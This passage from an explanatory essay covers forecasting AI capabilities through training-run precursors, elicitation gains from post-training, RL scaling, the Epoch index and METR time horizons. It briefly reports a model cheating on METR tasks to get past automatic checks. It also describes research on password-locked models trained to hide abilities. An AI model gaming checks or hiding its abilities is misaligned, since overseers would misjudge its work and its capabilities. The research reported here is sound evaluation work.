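The point at which an ability appears may look random at the start of a training run but become predictable later. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe used the first head of the induction pair, which attends to the previous token, as an early sign that the second would appear. The work is a preprint by one independent author and covers a single ability in small models. Researchers already knew the mechanism behind that ability.

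Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability being studied appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when the strength of the previous-token head passed a set threshold, a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point. Across the models, the order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the ability appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

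A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. It detected the jump as it happened. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that a method gives useful warning.

Howe used half of the runs to set a 300-step range around the forecast, and the range contained the true arrival time in all 15 remaining runs. Always predicting the middle of the full spread of arrival times would have required a range of 1,750 steps. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs, and it was right for ten out of ten with a wider network and nine out of ten with a different artificial language.

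The gap between alarm and arrival still depended on the training speed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 would mean arrival at about step 5,950, and probably between 5,550 and 6,800. This version was right for all five runs in a further test at a new learning rate.

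False alarms were the harder problem. To measure them, Howe made "blocked" runs in which the ability could not develop, either because the text contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. At first the rule raised no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful by itself, so the first head formed whether or not an induction head could follow. The rule then raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs.

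The fix was to issue a warning only once the head was strong enough and the model's copying had also begun to improve. This rule raised no false alarms in the same ten runs, and in runs where the ability did arrive, its median warning was 1,900 steps. That is encouraging, but with only ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in four.

The precursor may also appear suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token, which is the job of the first head in the pair. With the standard form of attention, the pattern that best fits the data switches abruptly from even attention to copying once there are about 300 training sequences. With a simplified form, the change is gradual. Forecasters might therefore be able to use the first head to anticipate the second, but have no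 warning before the first appears.

### What a forecast for a frontier model would need

To do the same for a leading model, a developer would first have to know which internal change comes before the ability. Induction heads are a rare case where this change is known. Howe notes that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and finding one for something like planning a cyberattack would be a research project in itself.

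The developer would also need runs in which the ability develops and runs in which it can't. A developer with only a single training run of the largest model can't measure the usual gap or the rate of false alarms. Howe recommends building a library of blocked runs, by removing the training data that an ability depends on or altering the network so that the ability can't form. Some should be traps, in which the precursor is useful for something else. Most of these runs would have to be much smaller than the model of interest, and nobody knows whether the proportion of 1.19 stays the same for larger models or for other abilities.

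Tests on public models can settle only part of this. Howe checked checkpoints from Pythia and from two generations of OLMo, another family of open models, and the precursor came before the ability in all three. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had the first head but could not yet repeat sequences. Howe's next checkpoint was at 21 billion tokens, much too late to measure the gap between the precursor and the ability. A developer would have to take internal measurements far more often.

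Developers would also have to recalibrate the alarm whenever they changed the training recipe, which they do from one model to the next. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, the method that was best at avoiding false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, but it stopped working when Howe altered the training procedure.

If the proportion did hold, abilities that appeared later in a run would come with more warning. An ability that appeared on day 60 would come with about nine days' notice. One that appeared at the end of the second day, as induction heads might, would come with less than eight hours' notice.

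## Allowing for what is added after pretraining

A forecast of what a model can do at the end of pretraining doesn't cover what people will be able to do with it, because at that point nobody has trained the model to follow instructions or work through a long problem, and it has no tools.

Post-training improves some abilities much more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models built on the same amount of pretraining computation. The base models were already close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below them on hard mathematics problems and on a test of following instructions. A forecast that extended the trend in base models' scores might therefore be about right on knowledge but far too low on mathematics.

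A base model's test results are therefore a lower bound on what people can get out of it, but the finished product may score lower on some tests, because training a model for one task can make it worse at another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model got better and the other got worse. Someone with a copy of the base model could return to it to recover a lost ability.

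### Expressing the gains as training computation

Prompting a model with solved examples, or asking it to write out its reasoning, is the cheapest addition. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing the gains from prompting, fine-tuning and tools. This unit, the "compute-equivalent gain", is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the addition.

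On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, for example, written-out reasoning improved the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one took about 540/62, or 9, times as much computation to train. Written-out reasoning was therefore equivalent to at least a ninefold increase in training computation, although each answer took up to ten times as much computation to produce.

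This probably overstates the gain, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because the larger PaLM had too little training text for its size. Hoffmann's formula, with the replicated constants, implies that a model with a better balance of size and training text could have reached the same loss with about 60 per cent of the computation. That would lower the gain from 9 to about 5.

The table gives some of their other estimates. The one-time cost is a share of the pretraining computation.

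| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
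| Software that makes a model try, test and revise its code | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that suited their own methods. A huge gain can also mean that more pretraining barely helps on that test. The figure of 3,900 is especially favourable to the method, because the developers trained the model on human preferences and then measured its success by them. Still, most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining. A forecast that leaves out these additions could easily be too low by the equivalent of a whole generation of models.

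### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one. The difference matters to a forecaster because anyone with access to the model may be able to bring out a latent ability with little effort, whereas teaching a new one may take a lot of data.

One way to study latent abilities is to hide some on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless given a password, then studied when fine-tuning would recover them. They warn that simple prompts often fail to show everything a model can do. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities without the password. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best. Giving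 examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer for it worked fairly well, while directly altering the network's internal signals did not. These studies test the methods more than they estimate how much hidden ability ordinary models have, because a deliberately locked ability may not behave like one that nobody has yet found the right prompt for.

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how little training it takes to bring out an ability. They trained only a few of a model's parameters, chosen at random, and froze the rest. They calculated how far this closed the gap in score between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the pretrained model scores 40 per cent and the fully fine-tuned one scores 80, closing half the gap means scoring 60.

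Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across tasks and model families, including reasoning models. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. It is hard to see how 200 bytes could contain the ability to solve science problems, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the other parameters.

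*Bits That Count* instead measures the information a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. Suppose the model predicts each answer before training on it, and its total loss is 500 bits. If the final model's loss on the same answers is 300 bits, the 200-bit difference is roughly the amount of general information that training added. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and in many cases a single example was enough to reach much of the model's maximum performance.

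An early jump in the score can be misleading, though, because the model may have learned the format of the answers rather than acquired the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which develops the theory behind this measure, distinguishes the two. Both measures also require someone to choose a task and fine-tune a model on it. They can show that an existing model is close to having an ability, but they don't predict when a future model will get that close.

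### What reasoning models changed

Writing out reasoning step by step was a prompting technique when Google's researchers tested it on PaLM. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which reason at length without being asked. This makes the 2023 estimates harder to apply. A forecaster can't add the ninefold gain for step-by-step reasoning on top of a reasoning model's score, because the score already includes the benefit of that reasoning.

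This training also takes more computation than it used to. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75 per cent of its pretraining computation. OpenAI increased the computation for this stage more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. Forecasters therefore need to know whether they can extrapolate the effects of reinforcement learning too.

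### Extending a reinforcement learning run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out. They trained models on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, and set aside 1,000 problems to measure progress. They described the proportion of correct answers, R, with the curve

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>)/(1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

where C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises.

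Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 64.5 per cent, and the later results followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual shape for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100 per cent when fitted to the same results. In three shorter runs of one recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points, and the researchers suggest allowing for an error of 2 points.

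The forecast was easier than it sounds from the number of hours. Based on the fitted constants, the model had made 93 per cent of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and would reach 98 per cent after 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 points, not much more than the margin of error. The run is good evidence that fitting the S-shaped curve can identify a plateau and that the recipe stays stable, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict the plateau from the steep part of the curve.

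Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had this difficulty with language models that play chess. Most of their runs ended well before the plateau, so they could not estimate the ceiling reliably. They used a straight line that adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation. This can work over a limited range, but the line must eventually fail because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent.

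The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Other recipes broke down, including one based on DeepSeek's method, which became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more answers ran past the length limit. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of answers that are cut off, since training typically became unstable when it reached 10 to 15 per cent.

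All of these forecasts were for problems from the same collection as the training problems. Results on a separate mathematics competition also improved, but in some runs with small batches they stalled while the score on the held-out problems kept rising. Cheng and colleagues extended runs to about twice the computation used for fitting. Their curves reliably predicted mathematics scores and averages over several tests, but predicted coding and planning scores less well.

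### How much the base model reveals

In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final score well. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The researchers found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. A developer could in principle use a scaling law to predict the pretraining loss, then use that loss to predict the score after reinforcement learning, but nobody has shown that the relationship holds for the largest models.

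A base model's rare successes might give a more direct clue to what the finished model will be able to do. If reinforcement learning only makes these successes more frequent, a forecaster could find most of the finished model's abilities by sampling thousands of answers from the base model, as in the PassUntil method. Cheng and colleagues' most common result fits this idea. Reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt success rate but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

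There were exceptions. On BoxNet, a task that one base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised its first-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Across six tests, about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. This is only weak evidence that the strategies were new, because 16 answers have a 44 per cent chance of missing a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent before. Sampling the base model is still worth doing, but its failure in a thousand attempts doesn't show that the finished model will fail.

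### Tools, software and more attempts

Tools can make up for an ability a model lacks. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could call a calculator instead of doing arithmetic itself, and it beat the much larger GPT-3 on mathematics problems. The gain depends on whether the tool suits the task. Toolformer could also call a translation system, but its translations did not improve significantly.

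Software built around a model can make new tasks possible. Davidson and colleagues describe a system built on GPT-4 that looked up chemical procedures, wrote code for laboratory equipment and synthesised several substances. No amount of pretraining would let a language model operate the equipment without such software, so the software's benefit can't be meaningfully expressed as a compute-equivalent gain. A forecaster would have to compare different software around the same model, or the same software around different models.

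Users can also get better results by using more computation on each question. In tests of DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, a version with about 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem did better than one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger model took about 100 times as much computation to train.

A model with an independent 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. As with PassUntil, repeated attempts are useful only if there is an easy way to tell which answers are right.

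### Making the forecast and setting a margin

Forecasters should state which additions they assume, including the amount of reinforcement learning, the tools and software, the number of attempts, and the budget for each answer.

The next step is to test existing models with the strongest elicitation available, which usually means fine-tuning on the task as well as good prompts and software. Testing models of every size this way and extrapolating from their scores is better than adding a fixed amount to the base model's forecast, because many additions help large models more than small ones. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, so even these scores may not rise at first as models get larger.

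Finally, the forecaster has to allow for additions that nobody has invented yet. One way is to treat the model as if it had more training computation. In the earlier example using Krajewski and colleagues' formula, a model that scores 55 per cent would score about 70 per cent with ten times the computation and 81 per cent with a hundred times. Another way is to lower the score that triggers precautions. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and met a warning threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

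The right margin is uncertain and could be ten times the computation, a hundred times, or more. Past gains ranged from nothing to factors in the thousands, depending on the task. Multiplying the gains from different additions would probably give far too large a margin, since two additions may fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found too few studies of combined additions to say how quickly the returns diminish or whether the total gain has a limit.

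Past stability may not last either. Zhang and colleagues used earlier models to estimate the best score that post-training could achieve for a given amount of pretraining computation, then checked their estimates against later models. The estimates held up well on four of six tests, but in mathematics the best scores kept rising. The researchers note that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limit on any test, and their method would detect the change only after models trained that way had appeared.

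The margin also has to last for as long as people can use the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again when someone invents a better technique, and restrict access if necessary. If the company has published the parameters, anyone with a copy can apply the new technique, and it can't take the model back.

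## Extending the trend of finished models

Outsiders can forecast the abilities of future models by testing every released model, putting the results on a common scale, and extending the trend. They usually see a model only after its release, and may not know how much computation went into it. Few people outside the developer have the access needed to train a series of small models of increasing size or to watch for a precursor during a training run.

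A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough for this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each new test, and their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that replaces it. The trend on one test is also little help in predicting the trend on another. In 2013, a forecaster could have extended the trend in speech recognition by two years, but had no way to predict that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

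### A few factors behind many tests

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to study about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted averages while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Three averages captured about 97 per cent of the variation between models, and one of them, roughly a measure of general ability, captured about 80 per cent.

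They then assumed that, within a family of models, the averages rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, though some families get more from the same computation than others. They also assumed that the score on any particular task is an S-shaped function of the averages, and that this function is the same for every family. Under these assumptions, even if one developer needs ten times as much computation as another to reach the same general ability, their models' task scores will lie on the same curve when plotted against ability. A forecaster can therefore fit the curve to models from many developers without training any.

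Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and GPT-4's success as a software agent could be predicted from its results on simpler tests. This is useful, but making that prediction before GPT-4 existed would have required forecasting its results on the simpler tests too.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to earlier models and checking it on later ones. For their main forecast, they used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and then used that rating to predict its score on agent tasks. They forecast that by the start of 2026, agents with little elicitation would fix 54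 per cent of the software faults in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and the best agents 87 per cent. The 33-point difference comes from what people build around a model, which the release date alone can't predict. They warned that both figures might be too low, because their method left out recent gains from using more computation per answer.

In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best post-trained score for each amount of pretraining computation as the score that 98 per cent of post-trained models fall below. They fitted an S-shaped curve using a penalty about 49 times as large for a model one point above the curve as for a model one point below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the curves give 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent on difficult science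 questions.

When they checked the curves for one period against the next period's models, the share of models below the curves was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored computation. The results are good evidence that a curve can stay valid for some months, but they don't show how well it extends to a larger model, because the check covered only amounts of computation found in both periods.

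### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, even though few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score is roughly

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

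where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. If D is 140 and a is 0.2, models with abilities of 130, 140 and 150 would score 12, 50 and 88 per cent. A harder benchmark might have a difficulty of 160. Models that took only one of the two can still be compared, as long as enough others took both.

The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. Extending the old rate from that month would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. The older part of the line is also much less certain. GPT-4's interval spans 18 points, from 114.6 to 132.7, while GPT-5.1's spans about 3.

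A composite score does not show which task models will be able to do next. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are almost level on the index, at 149.9 and 150.0, yet METR estimates that they complete 320-minute and 214-minute software tasks, respectively, half the time. Those estimates are uncertain enough that the models could be equal on this measure too, but the index can't be used to tell whether they are. The index is even less useful for a benchmark on which every model scores zero. The fit can show that such a benchmark is too hard for today's models, but not whether its difficulty is 170 or 250.

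### How METR fits a time horizon

METR uses a scale with a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(ln h − ln t)</sup>)

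where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success on METR's older set of tasks, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 63 per cent of two-hour tasks, 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 33 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve is so shallow that a small change in success rates shifts the horizon a lot.

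To find the trend, METR takes the models that had the longest horizons when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The slope gives the doubling time, which depends on the date the line starts from. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates, with a doubling time of 196.5 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

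### A forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. METR's January estimate for the older model was 320 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days, the forecast for the newer one is

320 × 2<sup>73/89</sup> = 320 × 1.77 ≈ 565 minutes, or 9.4 hours.

The table gives the results for all three doubling times, and for a model released a year after Opus 4.5.

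| Trend since | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Forecast for 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 92 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 37 hours |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | 19 hours |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, longer than any of the three forecasts. Taken literally, the two models imply a doubling time of about 62 days. But one model is not the trend, and either could lie above or below the line by chance. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports, so it contains all three forecasts. (She had herself forecast a record of about 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March thought this much too low.)

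METR also changed its method between the two estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that correcting a modelling error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent, the fastest forecast would drop from 9.4 to 7.5 hours, and the miss would be larger.

The choice of starting year has little effect on a ten-week forecast compared with the measurement error, but it changes a one-year forecast almost fivefold. The shortest doubling time fits recent models best, but it is estimated from the fewest models.

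### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

In its January update, METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though the models had not changed. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

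The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR had left out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

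This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the line upwards without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and recent models' horizons would be too short as well.

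Another problem is that a task's difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with the time it takes people. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 26 models with a flexible curve instead. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

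GPT-4 was at the bottom of this flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, was past the top. Crossing it may explain some of the fast growth between the two models. If so, a trend that includes those years would be too steep when extended to longer tasks. The result for Opus 4.6 doesn't look like a slowdown, but its interval is too wide to rule one out.

### When the tasks run out

To find where a model's ability ends, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show its limit. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

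The next record was even harder to measure. METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model completed three of five such tasks, its true success rate could be from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Because the suite has so few long tasks, scoring decisions can affect an estimate more than the model's ability does. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as success makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can get past an automatic check, but not for someone who wants the work done. The suite also has almost no tasks near 270 hours, or nearly seven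 working weeks, so that figure comes from extending the curve well beyond the data.

Adding longer tasks would help, but people would need weeks to complete each one, and they are harder to mark automatically. They would also change the scale, as new tasks did in January. A forecaster who waits for them should retest older models on the new set before extending the trend line. Otherwise, the effect of changing the tasks could be mistaken for faster or slower progress.

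### Whether the rate will stay the same

Even with a perfect scale, a forecaster would not know whether progress will continue at the same rate. Progress accelerated in 2024 and may have accelerated again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was speeding up that research. METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. As quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report estimates that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026.

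If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, a straight-line forecast will fall further below actual progress each year. But the cause of the speed-up is uncertain. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that greater spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up, and left open how much came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, though companies also spend on staff and experiments. A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right should probably give a range that includes both the old rate and the new one.

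The released models that outsiders test are also behind the company's best internal models. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by the usual rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

### Horizons on real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial for the trend to mean much. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes, all of which METR acknowledges. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure how much this artificiality matters, using what OpenAI and Google had published about AI agents in their own research.

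Naam calculated that agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He compared these 80 per cent horizons with those predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the horizon. The predicted horizons were roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, 41 and 33 times as long as the measured ones. He also found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies, so the gap was widening.

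Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new employee or freelancer with little background. OpenAI's researchers already know their projects and might finish the same task in a fraction of the time. Naam accepts that this could account for as much as a factor of 10, which would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

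The stronger reply concerns growth and uses OpenAI's own figures. The first two rows of the table show the agents' estimated success rates on longer tasks, as given in *Research acceleration* (2026). The other rows come from drawing METR's kind of curve through the two rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
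| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023. The 80 per cent horizon barely changed. The calculation is rough, especially at 80 per cent, which lies well outside the measured range. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes must be partly luck. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of work in October than in March. Regardless of which curve is used, though, the agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours in October than on tasks half as long in March.

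Naam is therefore right that an agent's horizon on METR's chart doesn't show how much real work it can do reliably. But his evidence of slow growth seems to depend on the 80 per cent threshold. Agents got much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones, perhaps because unclear instructions or missing background can spoil a ten-minute job as easily as a long one.

An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations and came out in the same week as Naam's article. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)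 reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A forecaster should choose the success rate to suit the decision. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a high success rate on its own work, and should measure that directly instead of estimating it from a benchmark. Someone worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the horizon at a success rate of 50 per cent or lower, because an attacker can often try again.

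## Abilities that nobody thought to test for

METR could extend the trend in software tasks because people had already written the tasks. Nobody can draw a trend line for an ability that has no test, and people name some abilities only after they discover them by accident. This is probably the best remaining argument that nobody can know what AI will be able to do, because more accurate trend lines would not solve this problem.

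### Why no list of tests is complete

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that no tester can try everything a language model could be used for. A chess program takes a position and returns a move, so a tester knows what to test. A language model takes any text on any subject, and people can fine-tune it for still more uses. They also think larger models are harder to characterise than smaller ones.

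One example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's full range of abilities.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" tested whether language models could predict if a person under arrest would offend again, a task the researchers believed nobody should give to a language model. They used data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and prompts from an earlier study of human volunteers. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

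Nobody would have discovered this ability, or the bias that came with it, without thinking to test for it. Accuracy improved as the models grew, and the bias increased smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, so anyone who had thought of the test could have run it on smaller models and seen the trend. The experiment is good evidence that models have abilities nobody has tested for, but much weaker evidence that those abilities would be unpredictable with the right test.

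The paper's examples of abrupt improvement are different, because they all come from tests that already existed. In one example, a family of Google models solved 6 per cent of a set of programming problems at 68 billion parameters and 13 per cent at 138 billion, after improving very little at smaller sizes. Google knew which ability it was testing, but it could still have been wrong about the model size at which scores would jump.

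An ability can surprise people because nobody had imagined it, because they expected it later, or because existing models already had it and nobody had tested for it. A forecaster who has thought carefully about what to test can anticipate the second and third kinds of surprise, but not the first.

### Learning from examples, and programming

GPT-3's best-known surprise was in-context learning, since OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text.

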